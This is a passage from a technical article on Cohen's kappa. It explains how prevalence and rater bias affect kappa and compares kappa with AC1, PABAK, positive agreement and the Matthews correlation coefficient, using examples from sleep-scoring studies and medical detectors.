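p_e = (0.90 × 0.85) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.78

and κ is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. The extreme version has 90 cases on which both say "yes", none on which both say "no", and five disagreements each way. Agreement is 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so κ is −0.05.

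The raters in the lopsided table agreed on 85% of cases, but they usually disagreed when either one gave the rare answer, "no". At least one of them said "no" in 20 cases, and both did in only 5. In the balanced table, at least one said "no" in 60 cases, and both did in 45.

The other paradox is that κ can be higher for two raters who differ about how common the condition is than for two who roughly agree about it. Here A and B agree on 60 cases in both halves:

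| | Similar totals: B yes | Similar totals: B no | Different totals: B yes | Different totals: B no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes | 45 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| A no | 25 | 15 | 5 | 35 |

When rater A says "yes" to 60 cases and rater B to 70, chance agreement is 0.54 and κ is 0.13. If B instead says "yes" to only 30 cases, chance agreement drops to 0.46 and κ rises to 0.26, although A now finds the condition twice as often as B.

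Both results occur because the chance term, p_e, depends on the raters' totals. Two raters who both say "yes" most of the time would often match even if they labelled independently, so p_e is high and the same number of matches gives a lower kappa. If one rater favours "yes" and the other "no", independent labelling would produce fewer matches, so p_e is lower and the same number of matches gives a higher kappa.

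### Prevalence and bias as separate effects

In 1993 Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed two numbers to report alongside κ, one for each effect. If a is the number of cases where both raters say "yes", d the number where both say "no", b and c the two kinds of disagreement and N the total, then

prevalence index = (a − d) / N

bias index = (b − c) / N

The prevalence index is 0 when the two kinds of agreement are equally frequent and approaches 1 or −1 when nearly all the agreement is on one answer. The bias index is the difference between the two raters' shares of "yes" answers. "Bias" here means only this difference, and neither rater has to be correct.

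Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, writes their formula linking the two indices to κ as follows, with PI for the prevalence index and BI for the bias index:

κ = (2p_o − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

If observed agreement stays the same and is less than perfect, a larger prevalence index lowers κ and a larger bias index raises it. If both indices are 0, κ is simply 2p_o − 1. The four tables compare like this (signs dropped, because the indices enter as squares):

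| Table | p_o | Prevalence index | Bias index | κ if both indices were 0 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lopsided | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Similar totals | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Different totals | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Prevalence accounts for the whole drop in κ from 0.70 to 0.32. In the other pair, prevalence lowers one κ below 0.20 and bias raises the other above it.

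Bias raises κ only when the tables being compared have the same observed agreement. A program that flags more or fewer cases than the expert still has a lower maximum κ, as did the one that marked 300 epochs when the expert marked 200.

The indices describe the raters' labels, not the patients' true state. For the program with Se = Sp = 0.90 at a true prevalence of 1%, the prevalence index is −0.88. The bias index is about 0.10 in size because the program flags 10.8% of people and the reference only 1%. A rare condition combined with a fixed false-alarm rate therefore changes both indices.

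Real examiners can produce tables as lopsided as the invented ones. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses a study in which two veterinary eye specialists examined 60 dogs and decided from the drainage angle of each eye whether the dog was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 52 "yes" and one "no" and disagreed on seven, which gave 88% agreement and a κ of 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, and κ rose to 0.77.

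A rare class does not always lower κ. The prevalence index was nearly as high for the right eyes (0.78) as for the left (0.85), yet κ for the right eyes was 0.91. The examiners agreed on six right eyes that failed and disagreed on only one, whereas on the left they agreed on one and disagreed on seven. κ falls when disagreements are numerous compared with the rare cases, so a class can be quite rare without lowering κ much if there are hardly any disagreements.

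With so few failing eyes, κ is also unstable. If the first examiner had also failed one of the six left eyes that only the second examiner failed, κ would have risen from 0.18 to 0.35.

### Ten experts marking breathing events

Sleep clinics count the times when a patient's breathing stops (an apnea) or becomes shallow (a hypopnea). These events take up little of the night, so they can be used to test how κ behaves when a condition is rare. In *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues (2024) used the same 50 nights as the sleep-staging study by Nikkonen and colleagues, again with ten expert scorers. The nights were recorded at home from healthy people and people at risk of sleep apnea, insomnia or restless legs. Each scorer ran the software's automatic analysis and then corrected the events by hand. The researchers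 compared the scorers second by second, leaving out events that were shorter than ten seconds or began while the patient was awake.

On average, two scorers agreed on about 94% of the seconds, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. These two figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.91 and that an average scorer marked roughly 5% of the seconds as part of an event.

The low κ partly reflects real disagreement between scorers. It follows from the same numbers that when one scorer marked a given second, another marked it only about 35% of the time. Pitkänen and colleagues also grouped events that overlapped in time into 5,307 clusters, and at least five of the ten scorers had marked an event in only 40% of them. The 94% agreement comes mostly from long stretches of ordinary breathing that nobody marked.

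κ was lower still for particular types of event. The table lists them from the most to the least common:

| Event type | p_o | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hypopnea with a drop in blood oxygen | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Hypopnea with an arousal | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Obstructive apnea (the airway is blocked) | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Hypopnea with both | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Central apnea (the effort to breathe stops) | 1.00 | 0.12 |
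| Mixed apnea | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Scorers agreed about central and mixed apneas in practically every second of the recordings, yet κ was close to 0 for mixed ones. Pitkänen and colleagues suggest that frequency explains part of the difference in κ between obstructive apneas and the other apneas, and they list the effect of prevalence on κ among their study's limitations. But obstructive apneas had the highest κ although two kinds of hypopnea were more common, so how clearly an event shows in the recording probably matters too. Agreeing on an event's type also requires more than agreeing that it happened.

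The pattern was nearly reversed when the same nights were used to grade each patient as having no, mild, moderate or severe sleep apnea, based on the number of events per hour. Two scorers gave a patient the same grade only 76% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.66 because the patients were spread over several grades, which made chance agreement much lower. The scorers therefore appear better at marking events when the tasks are ranked by percentage agreement, but better at grading patients when they are ranked by kappa.

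### Comparing test sets and enriched samples

κ values from test sets with different shares of patients therefore cannot be compared directly. Suppose one company reports a κ of 0.72 for a seizure detector on recordings in which 20% of the segments contain a seizure, and another reports 0.43 on recordings in which 5% do. Both detectors could have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Studies of breathing events have a further problem. Pitkänen and colleagues note that most earlier ones compared scorers over 30-second epochs, so two events 20 seconds apart could count as a match.

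The same problem arises when the condition is more common in a program's test sample than where the program is used. Ill people are hard to find when a disease is rare, so developers often collect a fixed number of patients and a fixed number of healthy people (a case-control design) or add extra positive cases to an ordinary sample (enrichment). Holzmann and Klar point out that whoever collects such a sample sets its share of positives, which need not resemble the share in the population. A κ of 0.80 from 200 patients and 200 healthy people does not apply to a clinic where 1% of people are ill.

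κ also falls when a condition is rare in studies of agreement between clinicians. Erdmann and colleagues discuss a study in *The Lancet* in which four physicians examined each of 24 patients, most of whom had respiratory disorders. For one chest sign, κ was 0.50. Physicians who were right slightly more than 90% of the time would produce that value if 10% of patients had the sign. If 1% of the people for whom the examination is meant had it, the same physicians would have a κ of 0.10. Several methodological papers recommend balanced samples for agreement studies, but Erdmann and colleagues reject that advice because a κ from a balanced sample describes a population that does not exist. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, had already urged researchers to study agreement in populations where the condition is about as common as it will be in clinical use.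 Researchers disagree about whether this dependence on prevalence is a fault in κ.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks, then tested them on balanced sets and on sets with class imbalances of up to ten to one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which also depends on prevalence, changed by as much as 0.32. They did not test κ, but for a two-class program with Se = Sp = 0.90 the formula gives a drop from 0.80 to 0.57 over the same range. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a challenge for programs that look for early cancer in the gullet, says that common ways of developing models do not handle prevalence shift well enough.

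A tester with an enriched sample can estimate κ for the clinic by putting the sample's sensitivity and specificity into the formula with the clinic's prevalence. The estimate is rough when the disease is rare. If the classifier wrongly flags 20 of the 200 healthy people in the sample, the specificity is 0.90 with a 95% interval of about 0.86 to 0.94, and at 1% prevalence κ could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.22. The calculation also assumes that the clinic's patients are as easy to recognize as those in the sample. Erdmann and colleagues note that a sample with too many clear-cut patients inflates κ further, and correcting for prevalence does not remove this inflation.

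## Is a low kappa for a rare condition misleading?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that κ is unreliable when one answer is much more common than the other. In one example, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. They both say "yes" for 118 people and disagree about the other seven, so they agree on 94.4% of cases, but their κ is −0.02.

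Gwet attributes the low κ to the chance term, which is 0.945 here. Gwet argues that this term is calculated as if all 125 judgements could be guesses, although competent raters guess only on the few cases they find hard. Feinstein and Cicchetti had raised the same basic objection in 1990, calling high agreement with a low κ a paradox.

Gwet (2002) had earlier proposed in *Inter-Rater Reliability* the common-sense requirement that if two raters are very good at recognizing both ill and healthy people, an agreement index should be high whether the illness is common or rare. κ does not meet this requirement. The two independent raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 agree on 82% of people at any prevalence, but their κ drops from 0.64 to 0.07 as the illness becomes rare. Their AC1, the index Gwet proposed instead, rises from 0.64 to 0.78.

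Many medical researchers have agreed with Gwet. In *High agreement and high prevalence* (2017), three evaluators rated the quality of 57 randomized trials. The κ values suggested wholly unsatisfactory agreement, while AC1 was in line with the observed agreement. The article concludes that AC1 would always be the appropriate choice.

### The case for kappa

Werner Vach replied to the critics in a 2005 article titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, defend this dependence with an example. Suppose that two raters each say "yes" to 90 people out of 100. Even if they say "no" to entirely different people, they agree about 80, so 80% is the worst agreement possible. If each rater said "yes" to only 50 people, 80% would be a good result. With 80% agreement, κ is −0.11 in the first case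 and 0.60 in the second. Vach and Gerke conclude that any reasonable measure must depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate.

The same reasoning applies to Gwet's 125 people. One rater said "no" to two of them and the other said "no" to five different people, so the table contains no evidence that either rater can recognize a person without the trait. Seven doubtful cases are too few to prove that they can't, but a high score would credit them with an ability they haven't demonstrated.

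There is also a way to read κ that makes no mention of guessing. The formula can be rearranged as

1 − κ = (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is how often the two sources disagree about the same case. The denominator is how often one source's label for a case differs from the other source's label for another case picked at random. κ is near 0 when these two rates are almost equal, which means the labels do little to distinguish one case from another. Erdmann and colleagues prefer this kind of interpretation. They think chance agreement is too ambiguous to be useful, because nobody can say how a rater who judged blindly would distribute the labels. They recommend treating κ as a measure of reliability, meaning how well the labels distinguish the cases in a given population.

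de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, explain reliability with bathroom scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for adults, whose weights range from about 50 to over 100 kg. The same error makes the scales useless for newborns, who weigh between about 1.5 and 5 kg. A population in which almost everyone is healthy is like the newborns, because there is little variation to detect and a small error rate can swamp it.

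Thompson and Walter found a practical consequence of this in epidemiology. Suppose a program with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 labels who has a condition, and researchers use the labels to study whether the condition is linked to stroke. They measure the link by the odds ratio, which is the odds of having the condition among stroke patients divided by the odds among other people. If 4% of stroke patients and 2% of the others have the condition, the true odds ratio is 2.0. The program flags 13.2% and 11.6%, which gives an odds ratio of 1.2, so most of the link is lost. If the true shares are 57% and 40%, the odds ratio is again 2.0, but the program's labels give 1.7. With equal numbers of stroke patients and others, κ between two independent readings of this quality would be 0.17 for the rare condition and 0.64 for the common one. The low κ is a correct sign that the labels are too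 poor for the study.

Thompson and Walter claim this only under certain conditions. If two readers make the same errors, for example because the same teacher trained them, κ will overstate the quality of their readings.

### Three alternatives

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, is

PABAK = 2p_o − 1

Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is the value κ takes when the prevalence index and the bias index are both 0. For two labels it equals S, a 1954 index that sets chance agreement at one half. PABAK is therefore observed agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and it always ranks two programs the same way accuracy does. Erdmann and colleagues nevertheless suggest it as an option for rare conditions, because it has a clear zero point and is more stable than κ.

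AC1 also starts from coin tosses, but assumes that raters toss a coin only for some cases and label the rest correctly. When a coin decides, the raters agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of cases in which at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet estimates it as 4m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' shares of "yes" labels. The estimate is 1 when half the labels are "yes" and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are the same, since frequent coin tosses would have produced a more even mix. The index is

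AC1 = (p_o − 2m(1 − m)) / (1 − 2m(1 − m))

For the 125 people it is 0.94.

Vach and Gerke point out that 2m(1 − m) is also the probability that two independent raters who each say "yes" with frequency m will disagree. AC1 therefore subtracts expected disagreement where κ subtracts expected agreement, which is why AC1 rises as a condition becomes rarer. In their example of the worst possible agreement at 90% prevalence, AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also approach 1 for raters whose labels are unrelated.

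Gwet supported AC1 with simulations. In one set, 95% of people had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. κ was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, on average, and AC1 was within 1% of it. But Gwet had defined the "true" reliability by the coin-toss model from which AC1 comes, so Vach and Gerke find it unsurprising that AC1 did better. Westover, Westover and Westover (2024), in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, show that even under that model AC1's formula is biased when agreement is neither very high nor very low. They prove that the best estimate of chance agreement under the model is the share of cases on which the raters disagree.

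The model behind AC1 may not suit the detection of rare events, because it assumes that an unsure rater says "yes" half the time. A technician who is unsure whether a faint twitch counts as a movement will more likely leave it unmarked, and so will a program with a high threshold. Those errors all go to the common label, where AC1 counts the resulting agreement as knowledge rather than chance.

Positive and negative agreement have no chance term at all. Let a be the number of cases where both sources say "yes", d the number where both say "no", and b and c the two kinds of disagreement. Then

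positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement estimates how likely it is that one rater will say "yes" to a case given that the other has. It is the same quantity as the F1 score. Lee Dice described it in 1945 and Cicchetti and Feinstein revived it in 1990, according to de Vet and colleagues, who recommend the pair for clinicians. Their example is two rheumatologists who look for worsening joint damage in 46 pairs of X-rays. When the X-rays are in chronological order, the rheumatologists see worsening much more often than when the order is random. The counts are invented to resemble a real study:

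| Order of X-rays | Both see worsening | They disagree | Neither does | p_o | κ | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33 | 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Random | 13 | 8 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

κ ranks the random order higher, and p_o ranks the two equally. The last two columns are more useful to a rheumatologist, who can see that in chronological order a colleague will probably confirm "worse" but may well not confirm "no worse". De Vet and colleagues accept that κ measures reliability properly. Their objection is that a doctor with one patient usually wants to know how likely a colleague is to agree.

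Positive and negative agreement are both necessary because neither is corrected for chance, so either one can be high for a useless program. If 80% of cases are positive, a program that labels every case positive has a positive agreement of 0.89 and a negative agreement of 0.

### A detector that found one limb movement in nine

Sleep technologists also mark limb movements, brief bursts of leg-muscle activity that can disturb sleep. Tripathi, Nasiri and colleagues tested a program called CAISR (Complete Artificial Intelligence Sleep Report) on this task in *Automated Analysis of the AASM Inter-Scorer Reliability Gold Standard Polysomnogram Dataset* (2025). The recordings come from a training programme of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) and contain 11,400 epochs, 422 of them with limb movements. A panel of five experts supplied the reference labels. CAISR agreed with the panel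 on 94.89% of epochs, but κ was 0.11.

Tripathi and colleagues do not give the confusion matrix, but their figures are enough to rebuild it. An agreement of 94.89% means 583 disagreements. Solving the κ formula for chance agreement gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.9489 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11) = 0.943

The panel marked 3.7% of epochs. For p_e to be 0.943, CAISR must have marked 2.2%, or about 251. Together they made 673 marks. Each of the 583 disagreements accounts for one mark and each epoch that both marked accounts for two, so both marked (673 − 583) / 2 = 45 epochs.

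| | CAISR: movement | CAISR: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: movement | 45 | 377 | 422 |
| Panel: none | 206 | 10,772 | 10,978 |
| Total | 251 | 11,149 | 11,400 |

These counts are calculated from rounded published figures and assume that the 422 epochs are the panel's labels. The rounding allows 44 to 47 hits. Across that range, CAISR found about one movement epoch in nine, and about four out of five epochs it flagged contained no movement according to the panel.

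The next table gives the indices for CAISR and for two programs that don't use the recording. One flags 251 epochs at random, the same number as CAISR, and the other flags none. The last row is for a crowd of scorers, about 6,800 users of the training programme for each of the same epochs, whose most frequent answer Tripathi and colleagues took as the label. The crowd agreed with the panel on 99.04% of epochs, with a κ of 0.86. The same method gives about 350 hits from these figures.

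| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | p_o | PABAK | AC1 | κ | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISR | 45 | 377 | 206 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random flags | 9 | 413 | 242 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Never flags | 0 | 422 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowd | 351 | 71 | 38 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

By AC1 and PABAK, the program that never flags anything scores higher than CAISR, and CAISR scores only slightly higher than random flagging. The estimator of Westover and colleagues has the same problem, since it gives 0.95 for CAISR and 0.96 for the program that never flags. Estimating the model's quantity better does not correct the model's assumption that nobody misses an easy case.

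κ and positive agreement both put CAISR only a little above the two programs that ignore the recording. The rate of disagreement shows why. CAISR's label differed from the panel's label for the same epoch 5.1% of the time. It would have differed from the panel's label for a randomly chosen epoch 5.7% of the time.

### Is class imbalance to blame?

Tripathi and colleagues attribute the low κ values for limb movements and breathing events partly to class imbalance. Epochs without events far outnumber those with them, which they say leads to a low κ even when percentage agreement is high. They also note that rare and borderline events are hard to identify.

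For limb movements, imbalance explains the high agreement better than it explains the low κ, because the crowd labelled the same epochs, with 3.7% prevalence, and reached 0.86. Individual raters can also score high on this kind of task. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, three raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 for periodic leg movements on other recordings.

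In the reconstructed table, CAISR's sensitivity was 0.11 and its specificity was 0.98. If it had kept both on a test set where half the epochs contained a movement, agreement would have dropped to 54% and κ would have been 0.09, so balancing the classes would not have raised κ. κ would have risen to 0.74 if CAISR had found 380 of the 422 movements in the original test set with the same 206 false alarms.

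The three experienced technicians in the study also illustrate this. Their κ with the panel on these epochs ranged from 0.12 to 0.57, so at a fixed prevalence κ distinguished between people who marked quite different epochs. The technicians normally follow rules that count leg movements accompanying breathing events, which the AASM rules exclude. Tripathi and colleagues had asked them to use the AASM rules but think some habits persisted. Such a difference is a real disagreement about what to mark, and κ should reflect it.

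Tripathi and colleagues recommend that future studies add sensitivity, precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and F1, because κ may understate how well a program detects rare events. In this case those measures agree with κ. CAISR's sensitivity is 0.11, its precision is 0.18 and its F1, which is the same as its positive agreement, is 0.13. F1 and κ are similar because the formula for κ reduces to 2a / (2a + b + c), the formula for F1, when cases that both sources call negative vastly outnumber all the others.

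### Where the critics are right

The critics have a stronger case when a test set contains only a handful of positives. Erdmann and colleagues describe two raters who label 100 subjects and agree on a single positive, which gives a κ of 1.0. If one rater also labels a second subject positive, κ falls to 0.66. In their simulations, with a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, the standard error of κ was 0.32 for 100 subjects and 0.23 for 200, so raters this good could easily get a κ that looks mediocre or one that looks perfect.

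κ can be imprecise when positives are few, even if the total number of cases is large. The CAISR test set has 11,400 epochs but only 15 with a mixed apnea, a breathing pause that begins without any effort to breathe and continues after the effort returns. A scorer who marked eight of those 15 and nothing else would have a κ of 0.70 for mixed apneas, and one more correct epoch would raise it to 0.75. For limb movements, with 422 positive epochs, one more correct epoch changes κ by less than 0.003. CAISR's κ for limb movements is 0.11, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.18. Even with some allowance for correlated epochs, sampling error is too small to explain such a low κ.

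A low κ can also mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of the raters' skill. Gwet's two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 at every prevalence. When 1% of people are ill, a person flagged by one rater has only a 17% chance of being flagged by the other, so a κ of 0.07 fairly reflects how poorly their positive labels agree in that population. But it would be wrong to conclude that they cannot tell ill people from healthy ones. Sensitivity and specificity are the right measures of that ability, and Erdmann and colleagues recommend them over κ whenever a study has a gold standard.

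Finally, κ gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, which may not suit the task. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small language model to pick out relevant studies for a literature review. Of 8,277 abstracts, a human had marked 34 as relevant. The model found 31 of them but also selected about 1,120 irrelevant ones, so its precision was 2.7% and its κ was 0.045. Judged by κ alone, the model would look worthless, but it would have let the reviewers skip about 7,100 abstracts while missing three relevant studies. Yamoah and colleagues consider misses much worse than false alarms in this task.

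AC1 is no better a guide to the model's value. Yamoah and colleagues call the model's AC1 of 0.84 strong, but a program that rejected every abstract would have scored 0.996. They also write that AC1's chance term does not depend on how often the raters use each label, although it is calculated from those frequencies. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, on a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, contains a similar claim. It relies on AC1 and observed agreement where AC1 and kappa differ, and judges both coefficients by Landis and Koch's bands. Landis and Koch wrote the bands for kappa, and Vach and Gerke object to applying them to AC1 because it is nearly always higher than kappa. They call pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 and apply the bands "an attempt of whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

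### What to report beside kappa

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests reporting two or more indices, which should support the same conclusion. The indices conflict for CAISR's limb movements, where κ is 0.11 and AC1 is 0.95. These values rate as "slight" and "almost perfect" agreement on a scale that Geijer and colleagues consider unsuitable for AC1. Readers need the counts to judge which index to trust.

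De Vet and colleagues say that the complete two-by-two table is the best information a study can give. A reader can use it to calculate every index in this dispute and to see when a κ is based on only a few positives. As summary figures, the prevalence and the positive and negative agreement cover most of what κ leaves out. For CAISR these are 3.7%, 0.13 and 0.97. The negative agreement of 0.97 is unremarkable, because the program that never flags anything has 0.98. When one source is a reference standard, sensitivity and specificity also belong in the report, so that a reader can tell whether a low κ comes from misses, as it did for CAISR, or from false alarms, as it did for the abstract screener.

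Studies with several classes need one such table per class. Four counts per class fit in a supplement, so lack of space is a poor reason to omit them. If the table for a two-class task is missing, readers can rebuild it from the total number of cases, the number of positives, the agreement and κ. Tripathi and colleagues published all four of these values for limb movements. If a study gives only κ and the percentage agreement, readers cannot tell how many of the rare events the program found.

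## Can kappa put the worse of two classifiers first?

Developers often use κ to choose between programs tested on the same cases. In a two-class task, a program never has a higher κ than one that matches or beats it on both sensitivity and specificity. But if one program has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, either can have the higher κ, depending on how common the condition is, and the program with the higher κ may be the wrong choice for the clinic.

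Delgado and Tibau argue that κ can rise while a classifier gets steadily worse, and that researchers should use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Brian Matthews introduced MCC in 1975 to assess predictions of protein structure. If the reference labels and the machine labels are written as two lists of ones and zeros, MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the lists. With a hits, b misses, c false alarms and d true negatives,

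MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Like κ, MCC is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones. Delgado and Tibau show that in the two-class case both are averages of the same two quantities:

α = (ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d)]

β = (ad − bc) / [(a + c)(c + d)]

κ is their harmonic mean, 2αβ / (α + β), and MCC is their geometric mean, √(αβ). The quantity α is the share of the misses expected by chance that the program avoids, and β is the same share for false alarms.

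The program that marked 160 epochs as arousals when the expert marked 240 agreed with the expert on 150 arousals. Random labels with these totals would produce about 202 misses, and the program had 90, so α is 0.55. Random labels would also produce about 122 false alarms, and the program had 10, so β is 0.92. These values give a κ of 0.69 and an MCC of 0.71.

The harmonic mean of positive numbers is never larger than their geometric mean, so a positive κ is never above MCC. κ and MCC are equal when α equals β, which happens when the program has as many misses as false alarms. The first arousal detector had 50 of each, and both measures are 0.69. With more than two classes, κ and MCC are equal if the confusion matrix is symmetric and usually close if it is not. For the invented night with five sleep stages, κ is 0.713 and MCC is 0.716.

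### Can kappa rise as a classifier gets worse?

One family of tables that Delgado and Tibau examine has one hit, one false alarm, one true negative and a growing number of misses:

| Misses | Accuracy | MCC | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 0.15 | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.49 | −0.02 |

MCC falls all the way down the table, while κ falls at first and then rises towards 0 because of the label totals. In the last row, 101 of the 103 cases are positive and the program flags two. Random labels with those totals would agree on only 4% of cases, so even a program that was wrong on every case would have a κ of −0.04.

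Their three-class family M2(A) behaves the same way. Each table has one correct answer per class. All the errors occur once, except for two kinds, which occur A times and A² times:

| A | True cases in each class | Correct answers | MCC | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 102, 3 | 3 of 117 | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| 25 | 27, 627, 3 | 3 of 657 | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 52, 2,502, 3 | 3 of 2,557 | −0.47 | −0.02 |
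| 100 | 102, 10,002, 3 | 3 of 10,107 | −0.49 | −0.01 |

Delgado and Tibau's tables don't support their broad conclusion that κ is unfit for comparing classifiers. Wherever κ rises in these families, it is negative, so the programs all do worse than random labelling, and nobody chooses between such programs for clinical use. The number of true cases per class also changes from row to row, because each new error is a new case. The rows are therefore different test sets, although Delgado and Tibau describe the problem as comparing classifiers on the same ground truth. The other families in which they find a reversal share both features.

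On a fixed test set the reversal disappears for any κ of 0 or more. Suppose the set has N cases, n_i of them in class i and n_j in class j, and a program changes one correct label i to the wrong label j. Observed agreement drops by 1/N. The program now uses label i once less and label j once more, so chance agreement changes by (n_j − n_i) / N². In the formula

1 − κ = (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

the numerator grows by 1/N and the denominator grows by (n_i − n_j) / N². That second amount is smaller than 1/N if the test set contains at least two classes, and it may be negative. When κ is at least 0, the numerator is no larger than the denominator. Adding more to the numerator than to the denominator therefore makes the fraction larger, and κ falls.

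With only two classes, changing a correct label to an error lowers κ whatever its starting value. A series of such changes can turn a program into one with lower sensitivity, lower specificity or both, so the second program has a lower κ.

Adding misclassified cases to a test set can raise κ. Opitz tests common metrics for monotonicity, the requirement that another error never raises the score, and finds that κ and MCC both fail. In one example, extra errors raise κ from 0 to 0.02 and MCC from 0 to 0.07. If κ starts at 0 or above, an extra error can raise it only when there are at least three classes. An extra error between two rare classes lowers chance agreement, and near κ = 0 this can outweigh the loss of observed agreement. This effect is another reason not to compare κ across test sets, but it cannot change the order of two classifiers that labelled the same cases.

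### A reversal that matters

Suppose that detector A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90, while detector B has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99. The table shows what happens when each examines the same 10,000 people:

| Prevalence | Detector | Misses | False alarms | κ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 500 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | B | 2,500 | 50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
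| 10% | A | 100 | 900 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 10% | B | 500 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 1% | A | 10 | 990 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1% | B | 50 | 99 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

κ ranks A far ahead at 50% prevalence and B far ahead at 1%, although neither detector has changed. They swap places at a prevalence of 10.5%. MCC does the same at 9.9%, so replacing κ with MCC would make almost no difference here. Accuracy, and with it PABAK, already favours B below 18%.

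Whether κ has ranked the worse detector first depends on what the detector is for. At 1% prevalence, B misses 40 more ill people than A but raises 891 fewer false alarms. If the condition is a cancer that doctors can cure when they catch it early, and a false alarm leads to one more blood test, A is probably the better detector. If every alarm calls a nurse on a night ward, B may be the better one.

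κ settles this question with an exchange rate between the two kinds of error. A miss and a false alarm lower observed agreement equally, but they move chance agreement in opposite directions, because a miss removes a flag and a false alarm adds one. With the first arousal detector, turning a hit into a miss lowers κ from 0.6875 to 0.6838, while turning a true negative into a false alarm lowers it only to 0.6850. A miss therefore costs about one and a half times as much as a false alarm. In general, with prevalence π, one miss costs as much as w false alarms, where

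w = (1 + t) / (1 − t) and t = (1 − κ)(1 − 2π)

The rate is 1 when half the cases are positive. It rises as the condition becomes rarer, and also as κ itself gets lower. The next table compares it with what A offers in place of B:

| Prevalence | Extra false alarms from A for each extra case it finds | False alarms that κ counts as equal to one miss, at B's κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
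| 1% | 22 | 3.9 |

A has the higher κ when the number in the middle column is smaller than the one on the right. At 1% prevalence, a tester who ranks the detectors by κ has in effect decided, without asking a clinician, that finding another ill person would justify fewer than four false alarms but not 22.

### Tuning a threshold to maximise kappa

A and B could be the same program with a low and a high threshold. A developer who picks the threshold with the highest κ will choose A's on a balanced sample and B's on a sample with 1% prevalence.

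If a program outputs an accurate probability of disease, κ is highest when it flags everyone whose probability is above 1 / (1 + w), where w is the exchange rate. A developer who reaches a maximum κ of 0.60 at 10% prevalence has therefore set the cutoff at 34%. A doctor who would accept 20 false alarms to find one more case would want it at about 5%. If a paper reports only the maximum κ, readers have no sign that anyone made this choice.

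The formula also helps explain why, in Holzmann and Klar's loan records, the threshold with the highest κ caught a smaller share of defaulters when they were rarer. The exchange rate rose nearly threefold, from about 5 false alarms per missed defaulter to about 14. But the number of good borrowers per defaulter rose fivefold, from 14 to 70, so the best threshold became stricter even though the cost of a default had not changed.

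Developers can avoid this by first choosing the threshold based on the clinical consequences of each kind of error, then calculating κ on cases they did not use to choose the threshold.

### Should kappa be dropped for classifiers?

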